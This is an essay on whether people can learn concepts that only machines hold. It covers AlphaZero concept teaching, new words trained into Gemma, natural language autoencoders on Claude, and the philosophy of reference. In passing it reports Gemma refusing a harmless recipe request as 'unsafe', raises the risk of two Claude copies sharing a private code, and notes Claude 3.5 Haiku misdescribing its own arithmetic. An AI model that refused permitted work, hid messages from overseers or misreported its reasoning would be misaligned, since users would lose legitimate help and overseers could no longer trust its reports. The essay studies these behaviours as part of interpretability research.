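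They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger, a large gap at that level of play, so these positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, chooses one and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in its activations that separated the chosen continuation from the rejected ones at every step:

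v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those along a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) after the chosen move and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) after a rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 0.9 for the chosen move and 0.3 for the other, so it could represent something AlphaZero selects moves to achieve. For something it selects moves to avoid, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues preferred directions with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

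Most of the resulting candidates were useless for teaching. Some represented things people already knew, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where the concept mattered. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others, then compared the results with those from training on random positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

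To check the remaining concepts for novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero. In the layer where they looked for new concepts, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both.

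The four grandmasters had all won world titles of some kind. They tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then tested again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the second test than in the first. In one position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook. The grandmasters' comments also suggested that they understood the plans and had not just memorised moves.

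Four people are a very small sample, and these four are among the people most likely to succeed. Comparing each player with their own earlier results also makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement came from learning a particular concept and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The student network was compared with a copy trained on random positions, which separates the two better.

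Even a much larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about how common alien concepts are, because Schut and colleagues deliberately selected concepts that a student could learn from examples. The 97.6% they discarded included familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position, so that figure doesn't estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien either. Their method would also miss any concept that AlphaZero does not represent as a straight direction.

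The concepts that survived often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke the usual principles of good play. These combinations were new to people but not very foreign, just as someone who has never heard of a centaur can understand one by combining a man and a horse. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of the concepts that only machines have in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's picture, but it doesn't show whether people can learn all of them.

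### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts, just as chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns they often need to discuss. A new word lets people refer to a concept briefly and combine it with other words, and it discourages them from assuming they already know the concept. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment.

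They tried this on Gemma, Google's language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training data was pairs of answers, and the new word came to mean whatever distinguished the preferred answer from the other.

Two of the words expressed human concepts to the model. One stood in for "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. None of Gemma's answers met the length limits in the test without the word, but many did with it. The other was used to request variety. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma repeatedly guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within 100 tries. The word raised that chance substantially.

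Only the third word carried a concept from the model to people, which is the direction that matters here. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the new word was trained to stand for what distinguished the highest-scoring answers from the rest. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to write one that was "extremely not" good, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The difference is modest partly because Gemma gives most things a 4.

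People learned from the recipe that Gemma disfavors refusals, which they could have said in ordinary English. So the experiment shows that a new word can refer to a machine's concept, but not that it can help people grasp a concept they lacked. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to something is not the same as understanding it. They also grant that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length. Their claim is therefore milder than their title, since they mainly argue that talking about machine concepts without new words would be hopelessly clumsy.

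### What gets lost in translation

If existing words can describe any concept, researchers should be able to translate a model's activations into English and check how much is missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does roughly this with two copies of a Claude model. The first copy receives the activations from one point in a text and describes them in fewer than 500 tokens. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Anthropic explains that the second step is needed because nobody knows what the activations encode, so researchers can't check the description directly, but they can check the reconstruction.

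The score is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip:

share = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The two copies first learned from ordinary summaries of the text, which typically gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded accurate reconstruction, raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was still lost.

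The loss has at least three possible causes, and different findings would support each one. It therefore doesn't show that 20% to 40% of what Claude represents consists of concepts people lack.

| Reason for the loss | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Noise that the model does not use | Removing the lost part leaves the model's behaviour unchanged |
| A poor method of translation | The loss shrinks with more training, longer descriptions or a different method |
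| An alien concept | The lost part is stable and affects behaviour in a specific way, and people cannot learn to recognise it despite serious attempts |

Some of the loss probably comes from a poor method. The share was still rising with training, though at a slowing rate, and shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, so longer descriptions might well raise it. It is unclear how much of the rest is noise. The size of the loss also doesn't show how much it matters. Suppose one quantity accounts for 99% of the variation in some activations, and a second accounts for the remaining 1% but determines whether the model refuses a request. A translation that captured only the first would score 0.99 and miss the more important one.

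A high score doesn't prove that people understand what was translated, either. Another copy of Claude reads the descriptions, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

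But the descriptions are often false when read in their ordinary sense. Given a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a particular source that the text never mentions. Training did not make such errors much rarer. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. A pair of models that starts with deliberately implausible descriptions can reach nearly the same score while almost everything it writes remains implausible. Reconstruction is therefore a weak test of truth, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other methods.

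One such check used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The change worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". So the descriptions captured some, but not all, of what the model was using.

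The *Jacobian lens*, developed by Gurnee and colleagues, starts from words people already use. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. As Pierucci and colleagues describe the method, it identifies patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's text. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns *J-space*. It covers only the part of the model's activity that the model is ready to put into words.

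Activity outside J-space may still involve concepts people have, because a model can use a familiar idea without being about to mention it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, but researchers had no trouble putting its real method into words. The lens can help show what a model is ready to say, but it doesn't show whether people could describe the rest of the model's activity.

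### Rabbits and wolves

Even when people find words for a machine's concept, they can rarely be certain that the words refer to the same concept the machine uses. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem between people. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an untranslated language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in that position. Philosophers call this problem the *inscrutability of reference*.

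Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that neural networks face the linguist's problem during training. If every photograph labelled "wolf" also contains snow, the photographs don't show whether the label refers to the wolf or the snow. People who study the network then have the same problem in reverse. Following Wittgenstein, Demichelis adds that people learn words from examples of their use and can't state complete rules for applying them, so they probably can't fully explain how a network applies a word either.

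This seems too pessimistic about particular cases. Researchers can show a classifier a wolf on grass and a husky in snow, and see which one it labels a wolf. They can repeat such tests thousands of times and change the network's activations directly, which no linguist can do to a speaker. Some networks, such as the adding network, also follow rules that people can state.

But Demichelis is right that people are also somewhat uncertain what others' words refer to. Two grandmasters who both talk about "space" on a chessboard may never have checked whether they apply the word to exactly the same positions. Nobody concludes that their concepts are alien to each other, because they agree often enough to teach, argue and play. It would be unreasonable to demand a closer match before saying that a person had understood one of AlphaZero's concepts.

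If agreement about new cases is the standard, a test can show that a machine's concept isn't alien, but it can't easily show that the concept is. People pass the test if they learn to apply the concept to unfamiliar cases and can explain what those cases have in common. If they fail, the concept may be alien, but the examples may also have been badly chosen, the teaching too short, or the students unsuitable. A novice who looked at the same puzzles as the four grandmasters would probably have learned nothing from them.
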